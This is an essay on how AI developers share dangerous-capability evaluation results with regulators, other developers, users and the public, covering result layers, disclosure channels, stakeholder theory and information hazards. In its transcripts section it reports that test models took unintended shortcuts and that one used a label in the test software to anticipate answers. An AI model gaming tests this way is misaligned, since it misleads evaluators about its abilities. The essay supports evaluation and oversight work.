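# Sharing AI model evaluation results with regulators, users and others: who is told, how much, and whether they can act on it

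## What is an evaluation result, and in what ways can it be shared?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could cause severe harm. In these tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, testers give a model a task with an obvious misuse, such as breaking into a computer network or correcting the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, and record how far it gets. Governments want the findings as warning of new threats, makers of vulnerable software want time to repair it, and researchers want to check the work. Developers also have reason to withhold some findings, because a full account of how a model broke into a system can also serve as instructions for doing so.

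### One test from start to finish

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes every stage of a cyber test. Google wanted to know whether Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, would make serious cyberattacks much cheaper to carry out. Its researchers picked four skills that such attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. With an outside partner, they wrote 50 "capture the flag" puzzles that exercise those skills. In each puzzle, the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Twelve of the puzzles are hard even for an experienced professional.

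The testers connected Gemini 3 Pro to software that let it run commands, write scripts and search the web, and that prompted it to make plans and revise them. They allowed 10 to 200 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if at least one worked. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard puzzles. The previous generation, Gemini 2.5, had solved six.

Whether 11 out of 12 is bad news depends on the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or make different decisions. A model crosses Google's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The number of challenges a model solves doesn't directly show whether it has crossed that threshold, so Google also keeps a lower "alert threshold" as an early warning, which Gemini 3 Pro had reached. The researchers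 then looked at 13 newer challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages, and the model completed none of them. Experts concluded that it had not reached the cyber threshold, and Google released it, keeping its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, names these steps. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one whose risks are already known. A bottleneck assessment, such as the 12 hard puzzles, tests for a skill that experts think stands between an attacker and success. A threat simulation, such as the 13 newer challenges, runs a large part of an attack from end to end, and is the closest of the three to the harm people fear.

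The same sort of exercise has since had the opposite result with a newer model than Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of 22 puzzles built around software resembling what OpenAI uses internally. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 10 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI's top cyber threshold, Critical, is again defined in words. One way for a model to meet it is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. Solving 10 of the 22 puzzles can't establish that. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a lab, and they weren't allowed to give it ideas. It broke into the browser's official release after a total of 41 hours and took control of the operating system within 12. OpenAI concluded that Astra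 was Critical and released it with heavier safeguards.

### The layers of a result

A process like this produces several kinds of information, and a developer can release one without the rest.

The top level of an evaluation result is the headline conclusion, which says whether a threshold was reached, not reached, or not ruled out. It is short, gives an attacker almost no useful information, and can be shared early. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* left fuller results to the system card. But readers have to take a bare conclusion on trust, and it depends on where the developer set the threshold. For example, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it did better on one set of biology questions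 and about as well on another. In between, Google had revised its framework, which Google DeepMind describes as now better calibrated to real-world harm. Someone who saw only the two conclusions might think the newer model was less capable in this area.

A score needs a baseline for comparison, such as an earlier model, a human expert or a person with only a search engine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 steps but never finished, so it scores zero if only finished attacks count and 50% if steps count. A score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A later version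 of Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

The test method matters most when a model fails. A successful break-in shows that the model can do it, at least under test conditions, but a failure may mean that the model lacked the ability, or only that it lacked the right tools and enough time. Testers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's ability with good tools, good instructions and enough attempts. On the 32-step attack, models get further the more computing the testers allow, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that even the best had not levelled off. OpenAI accordingly treats its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Test conditions can also overstate a model's ability. UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one doesn't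 prove that the model would get through a guarded company's defences.

Transcripts are the full records of what the model wrote and did. Together with the tasks themselves, they let a checker find out whether a score measures what it appears to measure. Google's experts read the transcripts of the 11 solved puzzles and found that Gemini 3 Pro had taken an unintended shortcut on two of them. They judged that the shortcuts made the puzzles only slightly easier and counted both. OpenAI's staff found a more serious problem in a protein test, where some trial versions of the model had used a label in the test software to work out how many right answers to expect. OpenAI is retiring that test. But the same material is also the most useful to an attacker. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and how the exploits worked, because some systems might still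 be unpatched.

Outsiders need to know what the company decided after a test to see whether the test affected what it did, although that decision is not strictly a finding. Developers' published safety frameworks differ on what should follow a test result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

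### With and without safeguards

A pre-mitigation result comes from testing a model without its safeguards, and a post-mitigation result comes from testing the same model with them. The difference can be very large. In June 2026, Anthropic reported cyber results for one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, the form without cyber safeguards, was the most capable model the company had evaluated on cyber tasks and scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development. Claude Fable 5, the form with safeguards, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters detect cyber work and pass it to Opus 4.8.

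Some safeguards are harder to switch off because they are trained into the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test counts as a wrong answer. One OpenAI test has 60 questions on the hands-on know-how behind biological threats. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, and the higher one is the most it could have scored if it had answered every question. To reduce the guesswork, developers also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

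Someone worried that the model will be stolen or that a safeguard will fail needs the pre-mitigation score, measured without safeguards. The post-mitigation score is a better guide to what an ordinary user can get from the model. If a score isn't labelled as one or the other, readers may overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### Channels

A developer has six main ways of passing some or all of this on.

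- A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the public document that describes a model and reports its safety evaluations. It can change after publication: OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct scores on a health test.
- A confidential report takes detail that the developer won't publish to a regulator or to chosen experts. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the Astra card as a summary of a fuller internal report, and it showed its detailed biological and chemical attack scenarios only to selected outside parties.
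- In a briefing or demonstration, the developer's staff tell officials what the model did, or show them.
- An incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.
- In a classified assessment, a government tests the model under secrecy rules. US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a process of this kind, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported.
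- Access to the model itself lets outsiders run their own tests.

A recipient with access to the model can produce its own result instead of receiving one. UK AISI exists largely to do this, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. Private firms do similar work. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra before its release, and readers can compare its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with the summary in OpenAI's card. Both report that Astra had a 59% success rate on a set of long attack scenarios. Irregular's account gives more detail on particular cases, such as a flaw that let a phone app alter text messages it only had permission to read.

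The right channel for sharing an evaluation result depends on the purpose of sharing it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) named four kinds of transparency that evaluations make possible. Its 21 authors include staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their "incident reporting" is broader than the usual sense of the term and includes worrying test results even when no harm has occurred. The report may go to rival developers as well as regulators, so that others can avoid training a model with the same problem. Sharing pre-deployment risk assessments means showing outsiders the results and the developer's argument that release is safe, early enough for them to criticise that argument before release. In scientific reporting, developers present results to prompt further research, much as early findings of racial and gender bias in AI models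 started a field. Educational demonstrations are videos or interactive displays that show policymakers, the public or a company's own leaders what a model can do, with the scores as supporting evidence.

These purposes call for different layers and different timing. A warning to other developers may need little beyond the conclusion and a rough account of the cause, whereas a critic of a risk assessment needs the scores, the method and the reasoning. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released Astra, which was early enough for scientific readers but too late for anyone who hoped to argue against the release. Only people with earlier access, such as the outside testers, could do that.

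### From model cards to the Seoul commitments

Model cards are older than tests for dangerous capabilities. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2018 as short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still calls them "simple, structured overviews", and its list now includes image generators and robots.

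Developers' commitments began to address severe risks in 2023. That July, Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new models. Fortune (2025) quotes the promise, which says the reports should cover the developer's safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A voluntary G7 code of conduct followed in October. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access.

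The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and others joined later. Leading developers that had not yet published a safety framework were to do so before the following summit, in France. Outsiders could then compare a model's score with thresholds the company had published before it knew the score, although a company can rewrite its framework, as Google did before it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The practice of publishing frameworks spread, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records that every member firm had published one naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

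These promises were all voluntary, but the European Union and California have since written parts of them into law, and developers now prepare documents for regulators as well as for the public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit evaluator, has a chapter on how developers write and update reports about each model. One model may now be the subject of a voluntary system card, a legally required filing and a private arrangement with a government tester, each with a different amount of detail. These arrangements leave open who should be told of a given finding, how many of its layers they should get, and whether knowing it changes what they or the developer do.

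## Who counts as a stakeholder, and who should be told?

Policies on AI testing often call for sharing results with "stakeholders", a term from business management. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) defined an organisation's stakeholders as all the people and groups that can affect, or are affected by, the pursuit of its aims. For most companies, this is a long but manageable list of employees, customers, suppliers, shareholders, banks, governments and environmental groups. For a company whose model might help somebody start a pandemic, it includes everyone alive. The list is nearly as broad if the model might help with a widespread cyberattack, which could affect anyone who relies on a hospital, a bank or a power grid.

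Freeman wanted a broad definition of "stakeholder". He was writing for managers, and he argued that some groups with no effect on a firm twenty years earlier could now affect it, largely because the firm had ignored its effects on them. He accepted the awkward consequence that some corporations must count terrorist groups as stakeholders, because terrorists can disrupt their operations and managers must plan for that. Terrorists are stakeholders in the same sense for an AI developer that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, but they should not see the test transcripts.

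Freeman advised managers to take stakeholders into account, but he set aside whether all of them have an equally legitimate claim on the company. Anyone deciding who should receive a test result has to consider that question.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed sorting stakeholders by three attributes. A group has power if it can get the company to do something it wouldn't otherwise do. It has legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is pressing and matters a great deal to the group. Managers pay the most attention to groups with all three. The three scholars call a group with power and urgency but no legitimacy "dangerous", and terrorists are an example. A group with legitimacy and urgency but no power is "dependent", because it needs someone else to press its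 claim.

A regulator that can fine a developer has power and legitimacy, and its claim becomes urgent when a release is days away. Large investors have power and legitimacy but seldom need a test result urgently. If a new model can break into a hospital's software, the hospital has a legitimate and urgent claim but almost no power over the developer. The people who would fall ill in a pandemic are in the same position.

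*The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) recounts a study in which Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues asked leaders of international development organisations to whom they ought to be accountable. The leaders' answers included donors, board members and the people their programmes serve. When asked to whom they were accountable in practice, they named mainly donors and boards. A company deciding whom to tell about its evaluation results will plausibly follow the same pattern.

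Power is a much less useful guide to whom a company should tell. A powerful group can often demand the results itself, but the hospital has to wait for someone to contact it, even though it is the one that must repair its software.

### Everyone at risk

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) quote the political scientist Robert Dahl's version of a principle from democratic theory, that everyone affected by a government's decisions has the right to participate in that government. They illustrate it with a novel about a billionaire who fires sulphur into the sky from Texas to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but foreigners have no democratic way to influence the project. Releasing a dangerous model is similar because a company in one country makes the decision and people in every other country carry some of the risk.

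The principle concerns influence over decisions, so it supports a claim to information only indirectly. People can't sensibly influence a decision if they don't know what is at stake. Some theorists in Fung and Gray's collection count information, along with time and money, among the resources that shape which choices people have.

But the principle, like Freeman's definition, is too broad. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that it must cover everyone a decision could possibly affect, because nobody knows who is actually affected until after the decision. He accepted that this means giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Under Fung's narrower version, which applies to private companies as well as governments, a person should be able to influence an organisation if, and only if, its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect that person's important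 interests. This excludes people in Massachusetts from influencing a school board in California, because its decisions don't regularly affect them. But Fung's wording doesn't settle whether a remote risk of a terrible harm, such as a pandemic, affects someone deeply. If it does, his version also includes everyone.

A rival principle, called "all-subjected", gives a say only to people who must obey the laws in question. A developer makes no laws, so nobody would have a direct claim against it. Citizens would have a claim on their own government, which could demand results on their behalf, but foreigners would have none. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and conclude that the all-affected principle has to supplement it.

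Another way to handle the principle's breadth is to give some people stronger claims than others. Fung and Gray think the principle is more naturally read as giving people influence in proportion to their stake than as giving everyone an equal vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, makes the related point that if rights to participate rest on interests, it is far from obvious that those rights should be equal. On a proportional reading, if a model could help someone attack a water plant, the plant's staff have a stronger claim to be told than the average citizen. In a separate article, *Infotopia*, Fung (2013) applies proportion to organisations too, arguing that they should disclose more the more they threaten people's vital interests. A developer would therefore owe the public more information about a model that reached a severe-risk threshold than about one that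 came nowhere near it.

### What the recipient could do with the result

Under a functional test, information is useful to a recipient only if it could change their decision for the better. Suppose a power company can bring forward a security upgrade for £1 million, and the upgrade would prevent an attack that would cost it £20 million. If the company puts the chance of that attack at 2%, its expected loss is £400,000, so it waits. If an evaluation result raises its estimate to 10%, the expected loss is £2 million, and the early upgrade is worth the money. If the result raised the estimate only to 4%, the expected loss would be £800,000, and the company would still wait.

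Fung uses the term "targeted transparency" for disclosure rules based on this kind of reasoning. One of his examples is the hygiene letter grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County must post by the door. Researchers found that the grades contributed to cleaner restaurants and fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning. Freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, rest mainly on the citizen's right to know, whether or not anyone uses the documents.

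The functional test also helps decide which part of a result to send. A diner needs a restaurant's inspection grade, not its refrigerator temperatures. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how people report AI evaluations and sorted the reporting problems by what they stop readers from doing. Readers who want to verify a result need the prompts and the scoring method. Those choosing between models need results they can find and understand. Anyone who wants to challenge a developer needs evidence about the risks and a known place to send the challenge.

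The functional test should count only decisions that make other people safer, because a terrorist could also make "better" decisions with a transcript. With that correction, it gives roughly the answers below for the groups with the most obvious claims. The law requires only some of this sharing.

| Group | Decision it can take | Layer it needs | When it needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether to question, restrict or penalise a release | Conclusion, scores, method and the developer's reasoning | Before release, and after major changes |
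| Security agencies | Whether to strengthen defences or look for a new kind of attack | Pre-mitigation scores and attack details, in confidence | As soon as the developer confirms the finding |
| Foreign governments | How to protect their own networks and health systems | Conclusion and type of threat; more where a secure channel exists | Before release anywhere |
| Rival developers | Whether to test for the same ability or halt a similar training run | Conclusion and rough cause | Soon after discovery |
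| External evaluators and academics | Whether to dispute the conclusion, and what to study next | Method, scores and, for trusted evaluators, transcripts and model access | Evaluators before release; academics at release |
| Companies building on the model | Whether to adopt it, and which safeguards to add | Post-mitigation scores and known failures | Before launching a product, and at each new version |
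| Operators of critical infrastructure | What to repair or disconnect first | Type of system at risk and the remedy | Before attackers can use the ability |
| Users | Whether to use the model, and for what | Post-mitigation conclusion in plain words | At release |
| Employees | Whether to object, or to report a danger outside the company | Full results for safety staff; conclusion and company's decision for others | During development |
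| Investors | Whether to invest, sell or press the board | Conclusion, company's decision and likely costs | When the finding could affect the company's value |
| People who bear the risk without using the model | How to vote, and which campaigns to support | Conclusion and company's decision | At release at the latest |

For several of these groups, the answer is less clear than the table suggests. A rival developer that hears a model can design a dangerous pathogen may check its own model, or may take the news as proof that the ability is within reach. A foreign government can use a cyber finding to repair its own networks or to attack someone else's. The case for telling these groups is strongest for the type of threat and the remedy, which help a defender more than an attacker.

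*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also matches information to recipients, though more coarsely. It proposes that only governments receive information about how a company develops and deploys a model, while governments, other developers and independent experts all learn about risks, harms and safeguards. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. For example, an advanced method for controlling a model's behaviour is both a capability and a safeguard, so it is unclear whether other developers should learn of it. Evaluation methods raise a similar problem, because the steps OpenAI's experts used to get GPT-6 Astra to take over an operating system would help an attacker repeat the result as well as help an outside evaluator check it.

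Employees provide results as well as receive them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that researchers at the developers are often among the first to spot a new capability or an early sign of danger. It recommends interviews with them and a well-known government whistleblower hotline with trained staff. Neither would be much use if the company kept the findings within a small team. Senior managers may also be poorly informed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that staff at each level have reasons to pass good news upwards, so the leadership may see only a small part of the information relevant to risk.

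Investors have power, but their interests may conflict with those of the people at risk. A high score on a cyber evaluation may mean future lawsuits, but it may also mean a product that security firms will pay for. US-listed companies already have to describe the risks to their business in annual reports. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers should also report the risks their products create for society, which those descriptions could leave out.

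Users are obvious people to tell about ordinary faults, because they can act on the information. Someone who learns that a model gives bad medical advice can stop asking it for any. Users can do much less about dangerous capabilities, because the harm usually comes from what someone else does with the model. Switching to a different chatbot would not protect them from a pandemic that someone else caused with the model's help, so they are hardly better placed to act on this kind of risk than people who have never used the model.

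### Where the tests disagree

Suppose a developer finds that a model used only by its own staff could seriously help someone make a pathogen. The national government can guard the company's computers and watch for suspicious purchases of laboratory supplies. A family in a distant country that has no AI regulator and little influence over the company can do almost nothing. Under the functional test, the developer should tell the government and has little reason to tell the family. Under the all-affected principle, the family has a claim to be told because its members could die.

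Defenders of the functional test can reply that individuals rarely use this sort of information themselves, and don't need to. Fung points out that when a risk is spread thinly over a large population, it is mostly journalists, campaign groups and other organisations that read disclosures and act on them. For example, about 20,000 industrial sites in the United States report their releases of listed chemicals to a public register. Few residents study the figures, but environmental groups repackage them and reporters rank the worst polluters. If the test counts what these intermediaries can do, it includes many powerless people it would otherwise exclude.

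It doesn't bring in all of them. Fung credits the register's success partly to an environmental movement that had been growing for two decades, and he saw no comparable movement for financial risk. The family in the example may have no group or newspaper that follows AI. Withholding information from people because they lack power is also somewhat circular, since lack of information is one reason they lack power. Freeman observed that ignored groups later gained influence over companies, which suggests that a test based only on the powers people have today will soon be out of date.

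The opposite complaint is that a right to know may inform people who can do nothing except worry. A doctor still owes a patient the diagnosis when there is no treatment, and on the rights-based view a company that exposes people to a serious risk owes them an account of it for a similar reason. Fung adds a more practical answer: where people can't act on information, societies should change their institutions so that they can. (Even well-placed recipients often face obstacles to acting.)

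The comparison with a diagnosis is limited because a doctor can tell one patient in private, while an announcement to everyone at risk also reaches attackers. Under Fung's limit on disclosure, an organisation's information should stay out of public view when publishing it would threaten people's vital interests. A company's wish for secrecy counts only so far as secrecy protects those interests. The family therefore has no claim to the recipe for the pathogen, but it may still have a claim to know that a model reached the threshold and what the company did about it.

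The two approaches therefore disagree less about who should see transcripts and attack methods than about who should be told the conclusion and the company's decision. The functional test is the better guide for transcripts and methods, since most people couldn't use them and every extra reader adds a chance of a leak. But publishing the conclusion and the decision usually gives an attacker little help, so people's inability to act on them is a weak reason to withhold them, and the rights-based case is stronger. The hard cases are those in which the news alone would create danger, for example because thieves could learn that a poorly guarded model is worth stealing.

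### "Relevant stakeholders", "as appropriate"

Many policies avoid choosing between these approaches. Campos and colleagues want developers to commit to "sharing the evaluation results with relevant stakeholders as appropriate". If "relevant" means powerful, a company would brief its regulator and its investors. If it means exposed to the risk, the company would publish the results, and if it means able to help, the company would contact the makers of vulnerable software. "As appropriate" also leaves open how much detail to share and when. In practice the developer makes all these choices, because at first it may be the only one that knows the result exists, and a hospital, for example, can't object to being left out if it doesn't know there is a finding.

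*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that leaves even more to the company's discretion. The company "may" engage outside bodies, including governments, "where appropriate". If it judges that a model has reached a threshold and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to" share relevant information with appropriate authorities where that would help safety. This information "may include" evaluation results. The assessors called the wording fairly vague and gave it half marks for information sharing.

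Under this wording, the company decides whether the model has reached the threshold, whether the remaining risk is material, which authorities are appropriate and whether telling them would help. It could keep its commitments without telling anyone if a model reached the threshold but the company believed its safeguards were working, because the risk would no longer be "unmitigated". But a security agency preparing for theft or a failed safeguard would still want the pre-mitigation result.

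There is a reasonable case for giving developers some discretion over whom they tell, because nobody can list in advance every finding and everyone who might be able to act on it. When Astra broke into a widely used browser, the most useful recipient was the browser's maker, which a fixed list of government bodies would have missed. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also refers to disclosure to "relevant stakeholders", but it argues that reporting requirements should probably be quite specific, because the kinds of information governments need are relatively clear and regulators are able to spell them out. For foreseeable findings, such as a model reaching a threshold before safeguards are in place, a rule could name the recipients who must be told and the deadline, and leave the developer free to tell others as well.

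## How much should be disclosed, and what should be held back?

A developer that knows whom to tell must still decide how much detail to give each recipient. Developers and governments give five main reasons for withholding detail: it could help an attacker, it could give an attacker ideas, it would invalidate the test, it is a trade secret, or it bears on national security. Most of these reasons justify withholding less of a result than people tend to assume.

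### Reasons for withholding

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A transcript in which a model corrects a failed step in growing a virus is a clear case, because anyone stuck at the same step could follow the correction.

The danger of disclosure depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Withholding a transcript achieves little if it repeats a textbook, or if anyone can get the same answer from the model. It achieves much more if the transcript comes from an unreleased model, or from a model tested without its safeguards, because an attacker may have no other way to get the answer. This danger is a reason to withhold transcripts, hazardous tasks and working exploits, but not bare scores.

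Publicity can alert bad actors to something worth trying, even if every fact was already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, a type of information hazard. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* raises the same worry about reports on AI and biology.

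Attention hazards are hard to test for, since nobody can count the attacks prevented by withholding information, and a cautious company could cite them against almost any disclosure. They are a weak reason to withhold general findings. Developers' safety frameworks already name biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers, so an attacker would learn little from a score in either category. The concern is more serious for specific findings, such as which of many possible attacks a model helps with most.

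Publishing a test can also make later scores less reliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes the test's questions and answers, a later model may answer from memory and its score may overstate its ability. This is a good reason to keep the questions private, but the developer can still publish the scores, the scoring method and a sample question. It can also give the whole test to an outside evaluator who will keep it off the internet.

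Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information. A rival could learn from a developer's training data, or from the tools and prompts its testers used to get the best performance out of a model. California's law lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents. But if secrecy is justified only where it protects people's vital interests, as Fung argues, lost revenue is no reason to hide a serious danger. A company can usually protect its secrets by removing a few technical details, which it can still show to a regulator or evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The case for secrecy is stronger when a rival would use those details to build a dangerous model sooner.

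Governments sometimes have a further reason to hold results back, because they may know something the developer doesn't, such as that a hostile state is already attempting the attack a test simulated. It therefore makes sense to consult them before publishing. But outsiders can't assess secret evidence, and an agency may have its own use for a finding. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, helps protect American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit if a weakness isn't fixed.

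### The costs of secrecy

If a developer withholds the method and the transcripts, its mistakes are likely to last longer, because other researchers can't repeat the test, compare it with their own or notice if the model found a shortcut. Open publication can help quickly, as it did in a case from cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published findings, made with AI, about a newer family of encryption methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that within days outside cryptographers had judged the findings interesting but no threat to encryption in use. When a finding is confidential, everyone else has to rely on the few people who have seen it.

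Secrecy also leaves defenders unprepared. A vague warning only partly solves this, because a hospital, for example, may respond by replacing the wrong system first.

A third drawback of withholding results is that developers can cite security to hide embarrassing ones. For example, a developer might withhold the transcripts of a biology test as hazardous. They may well be hazardous, but they may also show that the testers gave the model broken software, or that its safeguards failed at the first attempt. Outsiders can't tell which reason led the developer to withhold them. One remedy is to let somebody with no stake in the company read the withheld material and say publicly whether the stated reason is true. Another is to set a date when the withholding ends. Once a company has repaired a flaw, the security reason for hiding it is much weaker, and a company that still refuses to publish needs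 a different reason.

### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed precautionary rules for sorting the results of biology evaluations into tiers by audience. Under these rules, information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information or attention hazard. The table lists the main contents of each tier.

| Tier | Who sees it | What falls in it |
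|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, results on public tests, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques used to enhance the model |
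| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

A threat model here describes who might attack, with what, and how. The main findings in Tier 1, which the public should see, include the overall level of risk both with and without safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum says that 8 of its 18 items may change tier depending on the result. A sample question is normally public, with details such as the name of a virus removed, but a question that itself contains hazardous information belongs in Tier 2 or 3. The name of the tested model is also normally public. But if the test found that the model readily gives dangerous help and has poor safeguards, attackers could learn from the name which model to use. The developer should then withhold the name unless the model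 is already on public release. In that case, naming it lets outside security experts help fix the problem.

Items can also move to more public tiers. A specific vulnerability starts in Tier 3, and the developer may share it more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months. A report that some model is exploitable can go to Tier 2 straight away if it omits the model's name and the method.

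The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish enhancement techniques, such as extra training or software that lets a model use tools. Many wanted them public, because a low score means little if readers don't know which techniques were used. Others feared that publishing them would help people misuse the model. The Forum put the techniques in Tier 2 and suggested a compromise, in which the public report would give the hours spent and the general approach.

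Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the detail to check the claim and, if it is true, there is less to hide. When a model has crossed a risk threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for any single result, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most dangerous models, and readers can learn to treat a thin report as a sign of a bad result. A developer could reduce the second problem by publishing the same minimum level of detail for every model, whatever the tests found.

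The developer also decides whether its own result is hazardous enough to move to a more restricted tier. The tiers would constrain the developer more if an outside evaluator had to agree to each such move.

### Counting the leaks

A result is more likely to leak from a larger "trusted network". Suppose that each person who receives it has a 1% chance of leaking it, whether through carelessness, theft or intent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10% for 10 recipients and 63% for 100.

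The next step is to compare the added risk of telling each further group with the good that group could do. The illustrative figures below assume that a leak of the headline conclusion does 20 points of harm, mostly by attracting attention, and that a leak of the detailed task content does 1,000. The expected harm from telling a group is the harm a leak would do multiplied by how much telling that group raises the chance of a leak. Publication counts as a certain leak.

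| Group added | Chance of a leak | Headline conclusion: benefit and expected cost | Task content: benefit and expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 government testers | Rises from 0% to 10% | 50 and 2 | 200 and 96 |
| 90 outside researchers and staff of other developers | Rises from 10% to 63% | 30 and 11 | 150 and 538 |
| The public | Rises from 63% to 100% | 40 and 7 | 100 and 366 |

On these numbers, the developer should tell everyone the headline conclusion, since the benefit exceeds the expected harm in every row, but give the task content only to the government testers. Publishing the task content after telling the 90 experts adds less expected harm than telling the experts does (366 points against 538), but only because the details would probably have leaked by then anyway. Going straight from the 10 testers to publication would add 904 points of expected harm, for a benefit of 250.

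The calculation also supports choosing individuals over whole groups. Suppose five of the 90 experts could provide 100 of the group's 150 points of benefit. Adding only those five raises the chance of a leak from about 10% to 14%, which adds an expected loss of 44 points. The benefit is larger than that, so the developer should include them.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but they often aren't. If ten officials read a file on one server, and the only real danger is a break-in to that server, the chance of a leak is closer to 1% than 10%. For that kind of danger, the developer should count separate computer systems rather than people.

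The 1% is also a guess, and the chance of a leak depends heavily on it. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients leaks it is less than 10%. At 5% each, the chance is 40% with only 10 recipients. Even 5% could be too low if a foreign intelligence service badly wants the file.

The harm is even harder to estimate. Nobody knows how many people would try to use a leaked protocol or how many would succeed, and the worst outcomes of a pandemic may account for most of the expected harm. The harm also depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. If a rival would make it in three months anyway, a leak today brings the danger forward by three months, which may be much less bad than creating a danger that would never have existed. I would trust the calculation to compare releasing a headline with releasing a transcript,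 where the difference in hazard is large, but not to settle a close case.

### When several parties hold the same result

When several parties hold the same result, it may leak through accident, theft or betrayal, but one of them may also publish it deliberately and in good faith. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the member most optimistic about acting decides for the whole group.

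Suppose five laboratories separately find the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each studies the question carefully and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Adding more equally careful laboratories raises that chance.

The three philosophers propose that each party give weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision or taking a vote, rather than act on its own judgement alone. A laboratory that wants to publish should ask why the other four have stayed silent.

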